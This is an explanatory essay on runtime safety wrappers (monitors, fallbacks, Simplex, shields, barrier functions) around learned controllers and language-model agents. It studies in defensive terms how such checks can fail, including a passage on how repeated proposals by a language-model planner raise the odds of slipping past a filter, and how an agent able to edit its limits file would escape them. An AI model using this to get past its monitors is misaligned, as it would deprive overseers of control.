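# Hand-written safety wrappers around learned AI components, and the failures they cannot remove

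## What a safety wrapper is and how it works

A safety wrapper is everything that engineers place around a learned component to stop its errors from causing harm. A learned component is one whose behaviour developers fitted to data or a reward signal, such as a neural network that drives a car or a language model that calls software tools. Most wrappers have a monitor and a fallback. The monitor checks whether the system's current state, or the action the component proposes, is acceptable. When the monitor detects a problem, the fallback takes over with a simpler behaviour, such as braking, levelling an aircraft's wings or refusing a request.

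Safety wrappers have many names. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists safety kernels, guardian agents, safety bags and emergency layers. Aerospace engineers use the term "run time assurance", control theorists use "safety filters", and language model developers use "guardrails".

### Why engineers do not rely on the component alone

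Conventional safety-critical software is verified by showing that it meets a written specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a learned component's specification is instead its training data. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. There is also no known way to state formally that an image contains a car. Mathematical proofs of good behaviour exist for some narrow classes of disturbance, such as changes to an image below a fixed size, but the methods do not scale to large networks.

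That leaves testing, which would take too long. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) cites the benchmark for commercial aviation, which requires evidence that no failure is more likely than one in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to log that many hours. The component's own confidence is also a poor warning sign, because neural networks can be highly confident when they are wrong.

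Improving a learned component makes it err less often but does not address the consequences when it does err. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A relief valve does more for safety, even on a tank with thinner walls, and a safety wrapper plays the role of that valve for a learned component.

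A wrapper is also easier to check than the component because it only has to keep the system out of trouble, not do the job well. Its verification therefore does not get harder as the component becomes more complex. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe the attraction as separation, meaning that the safety argument applies to the wrapper, so developers can retrain or replace the component without repeating the argument. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated precisely when this holds. Hobbs and colleagues advocate the approach but still want some independent confidence in the component.

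### A learned driver with a brake monitor

Suppose that a neural network drives a car, and that a separate lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) watches the road ahead. The monitor has one rule. It applies the brakes if the gap to a stationary obstacle falls below

d = vρ + v²/(2b)

where v is the car's speed, ρ the reaction time before the brakes bite, and b the deceleration that the brakes achieve. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, the second the distance covered while braking. At v = 15 m/s (54 km/h), ρ = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², the threshold is 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m.

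If a van is stalled in the lane and the network fails to recognise it, the car holds its speed until the gap shrinks to 26.25 m. The monitor then brakes, and the car stops just as the gap closes. The intervention is correct, but the formula contains no margin, so a real designer would add a buffer. A wrapper's coverage is the share of the learned component's dangerous errors that the wrapper turns into safe outcomes in this way. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with this kind of monitor and measured coverage as the number of crashes the monitor averted divided by the number the learned driver would have caused alone.

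The rule can also trigger when it isn't needed. Suppose a better network has detected the same van and is about to steer into an empty lane. The monitor still brakes at 26 m. This is a false alarm, an intervention when the component would have caused no harm. False alarms are uncomfortable and can be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no visible reason may be hit from behind. They also reduce trust. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of an automatic ground-avoidance system for fighter aircraft, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

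Suppose a low, dark object replaces the van, and the lidar detects it only at 15 m. The car travels 7.5 m before the brakes take effect, has 7.5 m left, and strikes the object at about 11.6 m/s. The monitor did not fire when it should have, which is a missed alarm. The wrapper can also fail when the lidar detects the van in time but the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s². The monitor then fires at the distance its designer intended, and the car still hits the van at about 8.7 m/s. Terrosi and colleagues count both kinds of failure against coverage, so coverage measures the whole wrapper, including the brakes, and a monitor that detects every hazard in time can still have a poor score.

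The rule has to trigger well before any harm occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid the crash. A state is recoverable if at least one available course of action still avoids harm, and the monitor must trigger while the state is still recoverable.

### Four forms of wrapper

The brake monitor is a switch. The learned component has full control until the monitor detects a problem, and then the fallback takes over. Engineers trace this form to the Simplex architecture, an early design for pairing an unverified controller with a trusted one. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the safe controller only has to be safe and does not have to match what the advanced one can do.

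Auto GCAS, a ground-avoidance system, is a switch that can take control from a human pilot. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS predicted the collision, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That manoeuvre is its only fallback. Engineers call the switch latched because it holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the monitor stops detecting danger, so it can switch back and forth repeatedly near the monitor's threshold.

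A filter that alters the action avoids that jerkiness. At each control step, it finds the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the safety condition. If the network proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s² and the largest safe value is 0.5, the filter passes on 0.5. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe the result as a smooth, minimally invasive correction. However, the filter must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and it usually needs a more detailed model of how the system moves. Designers have thought much less about how to intervene than about when. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) observes that most existing filters still intervene in an all-or-nothing way, even when they use an optimiser to compute the correction.

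Switches and action filters offer the same guarantee, which is proved by induction. If the system starts in a state that the fallback can handle, and the wrapper allows only actions that lead to another such state, then the fallback can always take over at the next step. This guarantee depends on the monitor correctly identifying the states that the fallback can handle.

The natural place for a wrapper around a language model is at its inputs or outputs. An input filter screens material such as a user's message or a retrieved web page. An output filter inspects the model's text or tool calls and may, for example, block a payment above a set sum. The usual fallback is a refusal or a request for human approval. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) applies the whole scheme (monitor, fallback and switch) to an AI's messages to a person. Its monitor relies on deliberately pessimistic predictions of how the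 person will respond.

These filters resemble those used in robotics but generally offer weaker guarantees. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that the layered checks around large general-purpose models typically have neither a certified region of safe operation nor a verified fallback with formally specified conditions for switching to it. Language models can also try again after a rejection, which gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. Wan and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly admits each bad proposal with probability 5 per cent. If the filter's errors are independent, and a planner submits ten bad proposals in turn and executes the first that passes, the chance that a bad one gets through is 40 per cent. With fifty proposals, it is 92 per cent.

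The remaining form of wrapper checks the circumstances instead of the action. Developers build a learned component for certain conditions, called its operational domain, and a wrapper can check that the component is still within them. The National Academies give the example of a driving system meant only for freeways in daylight and good weather. A detector could use satellite positioning to check the road and a camera to check for light, fog and rain. If the detector contains a learned part, it will also make errors, and its designers must choose a setting that catches essentially every departure from the domain without too many false alarms. When the component leaves its domain, the fallback often ends the task. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes this kind of supervision for events such as severe sensor degradation, after which the vehicle must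 deliberately move to a safe final state.

### Hand-written, computed and learned wrappers

A wrapper of any of these forms can be hand-written, meaning that a person chose its rules and thresholds. Ferreira and colleagues show how this is usually done for a factory robot. They turn the safety objective "the robot platform must not collide with a human" into a comparison between the braking distance and the distance to whatever the laser senses. They call simplicity a key characteristic of safety monitors because it makes high reliability achievable.

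A computed wrapper comes out of a calculation. The engineer supplies a model of how the system moves and a formal statement of what must not happen, and an algorithm works out which states are recoverable. One standard method assigns each state x the value

V(x) = sup over controls of [min over future times of l(x(τ))]

where l measures the distance to failure and is negative once failure has occurred. In words: find the control that keeps the closest future approach to failure as distant as possible, and record that distance. If it is zero or more, the state is recoverable. For a car heading straight at a wall, Hobbs and colleagues obtain a boundary that amounts to v²/(2b), which is the braking term in the hand-written rule above. So in easy cases the person and the algorithm arrive at the same place. Wang and colleagues use a car on a race track, with position, heading, speed and turn rate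 all in play, and there the recoverable region changes shape with speed. Few people would try to write that boundary by hand. Human judgement moves elsewhere, however. As *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* puts it for one family of computed supervisors, the effort shifts from manual implementation and verification to the specification of formal requirements.

A learned wrapper is trained on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) work towards such a monitor for cases where changes in the world after deployment reduce the component's performance. A domain detector trained on examples from inside and outside the intended conditions is also a learned wrapper.

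"Derived wrapper" covers both computed and learned wrappers. The two kinds overlap in practice, since Wang and colleagues also describe neural networks that approximate the value function above when a system has too many dimensions to calculate it exactly.

### The basic account of risk

Coverage suggests a simple way to estimate how safe the wrapped system is:

accident rate = rate of dangerous errors × (1 − coverage)

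In one of the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues, an early version of the learned driver crashed 0.95 times per kilometre on its own, and the brake monitor had a coverage of 0.76. The product, 0.95 × 0.24, is 0.228 crashes per kilometre. (The researchers kept the driver immature on purpose, so as to have plenty of crashes to count.)

Safety wrappers are appealing because they reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. Showing directly that a system has one accident per million hours takes many millions of hours of testing. A component that makes a dangerous error once per thousand hours, inside a wrapper that catches 999 of every 1,000 such errors, would reach the same rate, and engineers could measure the two factors separately with far less effort. Multiplying the component's error rate by the fraction of errors the wrapper misses gives an estimate of the residual risk,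 the rate of harm that remains with the wrapper in place. The residual uncertainty is what is still unknown about that rate, including whether the multiplication was valid.

Terrosi and colleagues call the shortcut "illusory" because coverage depends on which errors the component makes and can change whenever the component does. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, object to counting successes and failures. A pedestrian detector may find three people out of four, which is neither a success nor a failure, and missing someone on the pavement is less dangerous than missing someone in the road. They propose instead to score how much hazard the monitor removes, how much it leaves, and how much of the system's useful work it prevents. These scores require a numerical judgement of how bad each outcome is, and test data that resemble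 the real conditions of use.

The formula also leaves out accidents that the wrapper causes and any loss of usefulness. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes an extreme case, in which a monitor is so restrictive that it warns on every input, leaving the network perfectly safe but unable to do anything.

### Where engineers disagree

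People disagree about where the effort should go. Some would write the wrapper by hand and keep it simple enough for a person to check completely. Others would compute it from a model, because intuition about which states are recoverable fails once the motion becomes complicated. A third group would fit it to data, because nobody has a usable model of a camera image or a conversation. A fourth would work on the learned component itself, because a wrapper around a poor component will either interrupt constantly or let too much through.

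Some of the dispute is empirical and depends on how hand-written and derived wrappers perform on the same task and which failures neither catches. The rest is about which claims are justified when someone has to choose ρ, b and the buffer before there are any accident data, the component will probably be retrained within months, and the residual risk may be too small for any affordable test to measure.

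## The case for a simple hand-written wrapper

One reason to write the wrapper by hand is that an engineer can check it. A driving network may have millions of fitted weights, and no reviewer can say what any one of them is for. The brake rule d = vρ + v²/(2b) has two terms, so a reviewer can read it in a minute, test it on either side of its threshold, and prove from the physics of braking what it guarantees.

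Aviation law strengthens this argument. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer (2020) explains that the software standard DO-178C requires developers to show that a program implements its requirements and does nothing else. They do this partly by tracing code back to requirements, but nothing in a learned component's code can be traced to anyone's intention. Cofer, an engineer at the aerospace supplier Collins, therefore surrounds the component with monitors and a switch. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the switch should prevent this from affecting the aircraft's safety. ASTM F3269, a standard for drones, follows the same reasoning. Its backers hoped that regulators would let a manufacturer change the complex software inside such a wrapper without recertifying the whole vehicle.

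Engineers of self-driving cars often call this pattern doer and checker. The doer may use any method that works, while the checker, which can veto it, must be developed to the highest standard. Hobbs and colleagues add that a simple checker suits aircraft computers, which have tight limits on size, weight and power, and that operators trust a recovery manoeuvre more when they understand it. A short enough rule may also contain no faults, and this possibility changes how engineers can calculate the residual risk.

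The argument's weak premise, which Cofer himself questions, is that someone can define a monitor and a fallback that are easier to verify than the learned component. This is usually possible when the danger can be expressed as a physical quantity, such as distance, that an ordinary sensor can measure. It is much less clear whether this is possible when the danger depends on what an image or a sentence means.

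### Simplex, one step at a time

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced, turns the argument into a design, in which a decision module chooses between the untrusted controller and the trusted fallback. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, apply it to a simulated rover that a neural network steers around twelve round obstacles. The fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s². A state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least this far away:

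0.2 + v²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.01 metres

The 0.2 is the clearance the designers want after the rover stops, the middle term is the braking distance, and the 0.01 allows for an obstacle that juts into the gap between two sensors. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 m/s, the sum is 0.41 m.

Every tenth of a second, the network proposes an acceleration. The decision module simulates one step of the rover's motion with that acceleration and checks whether the resulting state is recoverable. Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle 0.50 m away at top speed, and the network proposes keeping that speed. One step later the gap would be 0.42 m, so the module accepts the proposal. At 0.47 m, the same proposal would leave 0.39 m, which is too little to stop in, so the module gives control to the fallback. The module has to check the next state because the current one may be the last from which the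 rover can brake in time.

To prove the design safe, let R be the set of states that the fallback can handle, f(s, a) the state that follows action a in state s, and β(s) the fallback's action in s. An engineer has to establish that:

- R contains no unsafe state;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R;
- whenever f(s, a) would lie outside R, the module switches to the fallback.

For the rover, this takes a few lines of algebra. The conditions do not involve the neural network, although a guarantee that holds for any component needs a more careful proof. The conditions do require an accurate f and a correct reading of the current state. Where one-step simulation is impractical, Phan and colleagues suggest shrinking R by the furthest the system can move in one step, or computing every state it could reach.

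### Handing control back and retraining the network

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposes one dangerous action stays disabled until a person re-enables it. A rover under this rule would avoid the first obstacle but might never reach its target. Neural Simplex adds a condition for returning control to the network. For the rover, the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.81 m away. The gap between 0.41 m and 0.81 m prevents rapid switching between controllers. The exact return distance does not affect safety, because the decision module resumes its checks as soon as the network regains control.

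Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the fallback drives. The network keeps proposing actions in the background, a simulator works out where each would have led, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have triggered the switch. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the switch triggered in 456 runs. They then tested the network without its wrapper on 1,000 starts. The original network made a dangerous proposal in 100 and reached the target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, it made a dangerous proposal in 8 and reached the target in 970. Three million more samples of ordinary training helped less, presumably because most came from situations the network already handled.

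Their second case was a simulated artificial pancreas, whose fallback shuts off the insulin pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained its controller, which triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. These results are encouraging, but the conditions were easy. The rover's obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, and the decision module always had access to the full state of the system.

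A smaller experiment with a simulated pendulum compared two ways of training a network inside a wrapper. In one, the wrapper replaced each dangerous action with a safe one, and the network learned only from the replacement. The trained network then proposed a dangerous action in all 1,000 test runs. When the researchers instead penalised the network for dangerous actions, it proposed none. A wrapper that silently corrects mistakes can therefore leave the component as dangerous as before and fully dependent on the wrapper. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a later work, nevertheless favours retraining on the fallback's actions, because this takes fewer resources and needs no simulator. Its set-up differs from the pendulum experiment's, so the pendulum result does not show that this method fails there.

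### Checking each plan instead of proving the fallback

Simplex requires a fallback that somebody has proved safe in advance. That is easy for a rover that can stop and hard for fifteen aircraft on crossing paths, none of which can stop. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, drop the requirement. Their fallback can be a neural network that is sometimes wrong, because the decision module checks what it produces. At each time step:

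1. The main controller proposes a single command.
2. The fallback builds a plan that begins with that command and ends in a condition the system can hold indefinitely, such as a car parked at the roadside or aircraft flying in separate circles.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the outcome depends on disturbances such as wind, it computes all the states that could result.
4. If the plan is safe throughout, the module stores it in place of the old one and carries out the first command.
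5. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

The system therefore always holds a plan that has passed inspection. If it starts with one, and the decision module never accepts an unsafe plan, it stays safe whatever the two controllers produce. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a decision module that rejects every plan would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one about usefulness. It shows that the main controller keeps control at every step if its commands are always recoverable and the fallback and the decision module both find a safe plan whenever one exists. In one simulation, neural networks steered a group of F-16s across a circle, and two collided. With the architecture in place, fifteen aircraft crossed in a roundabout-like pattern with at least 1,500 feet between them.

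With this extension, the fallback no longer needs to be verified, but the checker has to be trusted instead, and it needs an accurate model of the system and enough computing time to use it. The checker is also a longer program than the rover's one-line rule, so it loses some of the original appeal of a simple wrapper.

### A long deployment on the F-16

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-avoidance system, is the best-known wrapper of this kind in long service. The untrusted controller it wraps is a human pilot, so its record is not direct evidence about learned components. The record still shows whether a fixed rule with a fixed fallback can work for years in difficult conditions without its users rejecting it.

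Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* traces the idea to the 1980s. Engineers had a working system by the early 1990s, but the Air Force stopped the programme on the basis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that data and found that it counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. After adding those hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too late or was incapacitated. The Air Force went ahead, and the system entered service in 2014.

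Its designers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions, which is its purpose. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to its acceptance. The first two requirements produce plain prohibitions. The system must not act during aerial refuelling or landing, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Each prohibition gives up some coverage to avoid a harmful or unwanted intervention. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

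Outside those situations, the system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain, raised by a safety buffer. If the path meets the raised terrain, the system begins the roll and pull-up, at five times the force of gravity. People chose the manoeuvre, the buffer and the prohibitions, but the system computes the predicted path from a model of the aircraft.

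The buffer has to be small enough that pilots rarely notice the system. In a 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From these runs, the designers decided that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

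A fixed manoeuvre is also practical to test, whereas no comparable test programme could cover everything a pilot might do. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries fail.

Counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli arm repeated those numbers as a minimum in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would receive the system, according to the news site NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения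 с землей* (2026). The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) gives a higher figure of 15 people, which appears to include three pilots whom software saved in addition to those in the F-16s.

By any of these counts, the system has already saved more than the 10 lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service. But a count of saves has the same defect that Mapes found in the earlier study. It leaves out flying hours, crashes the system failed to prevent, and unnecessary recoveries. The record is strong evidence that the wrapper works when it acts, but weaker evidence about its coverage.

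A learned component may also be harder to wrap than a pilot. Pilots rarely fly toward the ground by accident, whereas a network trained to save time may routinely operate close to the monitor's threshold. Small errors in the threshold would then matter far more often.

### The same design around language-model agents

Researchers still propose this layer for much newer components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda, argues against making a large general-purpose model the trusted core of a vehicle, drone or robot, because information passes through many stages between a sensor and a physical action, and errors can enter at each one. A model's high benchmark score therefore does not establish that the whole machine will fail safely in unfamiliar conditions. The agenda proposes a Simplex wrapper around the learned controller. It also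 calls for learned components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, which would give the monitor a definite signal to act on. The proposal has not yet been tested.

The agenda does not cover agents that act only through software, but the same design applies to them. Suppose a company uses a language model to pay its invoices. Fixed permissions let the model's login read invoices and create payments but not open the payroll system. An allow-list restricts payments to suppliers already on file. A rule on tool calls rejects any payment that is above £500 or would take the day's total above £2,000, and passes the request to a person. An ordinary program enforces these limits. It reads the payee and the amount in each call and ignores the model's explanation of why the payment is urgent.

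| Part of the design | Rover | Auto GCAS | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Neural network | Human pilot | Language model |
| Check | Could the rover still brake in time after the next step? | Would the recovery path meet the terrain plus a buffer? | Are the payee, the amount and the day's total within the limits? |
| Fallback | Brake | Roll level and pull up | Refuse and ask a person |
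| Return of control | Nearest obstacle at least 0.81 m away | Path clear of the terrain | At the next call |

The argument for simplicity is strongest for a rule such as a £2,000 daily limit on what an agent can pay out without a person's approval. The limit holds however badly the model behaves and whoever has manipulated it. Proving this requires no knowledge of the model, only that the wrapper counts correctly and that the agent has no other route to the money, such as permission to edit the file that holds the limits. A fixed rule also gives the same answer every time, so the agent gains nothing by submitting the same forbidden payment repeatedly.

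The limits do not check whether the £2,000 went to the right suppliers for the right goods, and a refusal cannot undo a payment that the program has already allowed. Similarly, the artificial pancreas's fallback can stop the insulin but cannot take back a dose. For an agent, the strictest rules should therefore apply to actions that nobody can reverse. The model can be left to move a file to a recycle bin, but permanent deletion should wait for a person's approval.

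### Are simple rules too cautious?

The usual complaint about hand-written wrappers is that they keep a system safe by interfering too much. Hobbs and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a safe region engineers write down in advance is often much smaller than the true one. For example, a crude rule for the rover might require 0.41 m of clearance at all times because the rover needs that much at top speed, even though 0.26 m is enough at half that speed.

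Defenders reply that most of this drawback comes from crude versions of the idea. The rover's actual rule already varies with speed. Auto GCAS checks the recovery path, which lets a pilot fly low over flat ground where a fixed minimum altitude would trigger constant interventions. Returning control to the network also means that one intervention need not end the task. This rescued the task in the rover trial, but the fallback was still in charge for a long time. It ran for 70,974 time steps across the 456 runs that triggered it, or about 156 steps (16 seconds) per run, slightly longer than the network usually took to finish a run alone.

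A fallback milder than a full stop can also help. In Cofer's demonstration, an aircraft steered along a taxiway using a learned estimate of its centre line. Conventional monitors, based on satellite positioning, classical image processing and inertial sensors, checked how far the aircraft had strayed and could slow it down before halting it. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and the extra time may let the learned estimate recover or the monitors' readings become more certain. To provoke errors, the engineers trained the component only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report how many needless stops the slower setting avoided.

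These refinements also have drawbacks. A tighter envelope needs a better model of the system, which gives reviewers more to check, and a smaller buffer leaves less room for error. Auto GCAS lets the pilot make this trade-off by selecting a "min" mode for low flying, which interrupts less often but gives less protection.

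## The case for deriving the wrapper from a model or from data

A hand-written wrapper is limited by its author's judgement of which states are recoverable, and people judge this badly when actions have delayed effects. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hot-water tank with a learned controller. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, it adds between 1 and 2 litres a second, and users draw off between 0 and 1. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

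Suppose an engineer has to write down the highest level at which the controller may open the valve. The right answer is 93 litres, because the valve has to stay open for three seconds and can add 6 litres in that time. An engineer who looks only one second ahead would allow for just 2 litres and write 97. If the controller then opens the valve at 95 litres, the tank looks normal for another two seconds, but the controller can no longer rule out an overflow.

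A computed wrapper can avoid such mistakes because a computer can work through every possible sequence of events. A learned wrapper is useful where no equation defines the limit, such as the point at which a blurred road sign becomes unreadable or an answer about a virus becomes dangerous.

### Shield synthesis as a game

Alshiekh and colleagues call their computed wrapper a shield. The engineer supplies a safety specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the level is always below 100", and an abstraction, a simplified model that lists everything the environment might do in response to each action. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment, which the controller wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. The game treats the environment as an opponent, although the real one is not, because a controller that can win against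 the worst possible responses is safe against all the others too.

A small grid shows how the algorithm solves the game. A robot works on a loading dock made of six cells in a row, and cell 6 is the drop at the end. Each turn, the robot moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays where it is. Cells 1 and 2 are sheltered. If the move leaves the robot in cell 3, 4 or 5, a gust may then push it up to two cells to the right. The algorithm deletes losing cells until none is left to delete:

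1. It deletes cell 6, where the robot has already fallen.
2. It looks for cells from which every move could end in cell 6. In cell 5, the best move is left to cell 4, but a gust could carry the robot from there over the edge. The algorithm deletes cell 5.
3. It repeats the search, now treating cell 5 as lost. From cell 4, the best move is left to cell 3, and a gust could carry the robot from there to cell 5. The algorithm deletes cell 4.
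4. It searches again. From cell 3 the robot can move left into shelter, and in cells 1 and 2 it can stay put. There is nothing more to delete.

Cells 1, 2 and 3 are the recoverable states. Cell 4 is not recoverable, because a strong gust on each of the next two turns would push a robot there over the edge whatever it did. A person drawing the boundary by eye could easily include cell 4, since a robot there is two cells from the drop and cannot fall on the next turn if it moves away.

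In symbols, if W₀ is the set of safe states and δ(s, a, e) is the state that follows when the controller takes action a in state s and the environment responds with e, each round computes

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : for some action a, δ(s, a, e) is in Wₖ for every response e}

The shield then allows only actions that keep the system inside the final set however the environment responds. In cell 3, it allows only a move left. In cell 2, it forbids a move right, even though cell 3 is recoverable, because a gust could carry the robot further before its next turn.

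The tank works the same way, but its game has 602 states because the algorithm has to track how recently the valve switched as well as the water level. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, since users could draw off 3 litres before a closed valve may open again.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. Whenever it forbids an action, there is some environment consistent with the abstraction in which that action could lead to a violation, whatever the controller did next. This addresses the complaint that safe regions written in advance are too small, but the proof holds only relative to the abstraction. If the engineer allowed for gusts that never occur on the real dock, the shield will forbid harmless moves.

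The result is also easier to check than to find. For the loading dock, a reviewer can confirm in one pass that cells 1 to 3 exclude the drop and that each has a move that keeps the robot within those cells. These are essentially the conditions that a Simplex fallback has to meet, so a computed wrapper can keep much of the checkability that people value in a hand-written one.

The main obstacle is size, because each extra variable multiplies the number of states. Ten variables with 100 values each would give 10²⁰. Alshiekh and colleagues reply that the abstraction needs only what matters for safety. The tank's controller is learning to save energy, and nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield can ignore the heater because it doesn't matter for safety.

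### Control barrier functions

Distance and speed vary continuously, which makes a table of states awkward. Control theorists often use a control barrier function instead, a method that *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out. The engineer chooses a function h of the system's state that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the recoverable region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The wrapper then enforces

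dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = γh for a constant γ. The condition limits how fast the margin may shrink. When the margin is large it may shrink quickly, near the boundary it may shrink only slowly, and on the boundary it may not shrink at all. With α(h) = γh, the margin after time t is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

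For the car approaching a stalled van, a suitable margin is the gap minus the braking distance, h = d − v²/(2b). If a is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − va/b. Substituting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

With v = 15 m/s, b = 6 m/s² and γ = 0.8 per second, h is 21.25 m when the car is 40 m from the van, and the largest permitted acceleration is 0.8 m/s². If the network proposes 2 m/s², the wrapper passes on 0.8. If the car reaches 30 m at the same speed, the limit is −2.4 m/s², so the wrapper makes it brake gently. The hand-written rule from earlier, with its half-second reaction time, would leave the network in control until 26.25 m and then brake at the full 6 m/s².

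When there are several controls, such as steering and braking, the wrapper works as the action filter described earlier, with the barrier condition as its safety test:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where u is the list of commands. For most vehicles and robots, dh/dt depends linearly on u, and a small computer can solve this kind of problem many times a second.

The hard part is choosing h. If the engineer used the gap alone, h = d, then dh/dt = −v. This does not contain the acceleration, so the condition does not limit what the network may command at that moment. By the time the gap is small enough to cause concern, the car may be unable to stop. A valid h must leave at least one available command that satisfies the condition in every state where h is zero or more. The braking-distance version meets this requirement because full braking makes dh/dt zero.

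An engineer who picks h by hand therefore already needs a good idea of the recoverable region, which weakens the claim that the method removes the need to judge it. But a mathematical test catches a bad guess before it can cause a failure on the road. If the system has few enough variables, the engineer can instead compute h with the value function described earlier. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes using control barrier functions on a full-sized aircraft, VISTA, an F-16 adapted for flight research.

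### ModelPlex and the gap between model and reality

Shields and barrier functions protect a system only if it behaves as the model predicts. In the shield's game, the controller wins in any state where the environment has departed from the abstraction. This is reasonable, since no algorithm can plan for events outside its model, but it means the guarantee can lapse without warning. If a burst pipe adds 5 litres a second to the tank, the shield's calculation no longer applies.

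In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) accept that "any model we could possibly build necessarily deviates from the real world". Their method turns a proof about a model into a runtime check that reality still matches the model.

The proof comes first. The engineer describes the controller and the physics together as a hybrid program, which mixes a computer's discrete decisions with the differential equations of motion. The program can leave decisions open. It might say that the car may accelerate or brake as it likes while the gap is large enough, and must brake otherwise. A proof about this program covers every controller that stays within the permitted choices, including a neural network. The engineer then uses a theorem prover to establish

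A → [α*]S

which means that if the starting conditions A hold, then S, the safety property, holds after any number of passes through the control loop α.

Attempting the proof can expose assumptions that people forget to state. Platzer (2019) gives the example of a bouncing ball in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*. His first formula for the seemingly obvious claim that a ball starting at height H never rises above H is false, because it omits the condition that the ball starts at rest. A ball thrown upwards from H will go higher. The proof succeeds only after he adds this condition and a few others. His group's prover, KeYmaera X, has supported the same kind of work on ground robots, railways and ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft.

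The next step produces the check. It compares the system's state before and after one pass through the loop, and passes if some run of the model could have led from one to the other. The prover turns this condition into ordinary arithmetic. For a car that holds an acceleration a for a time t, the check is roughly

v⁺ = v + at and d⁺ = d − vt − at²/2

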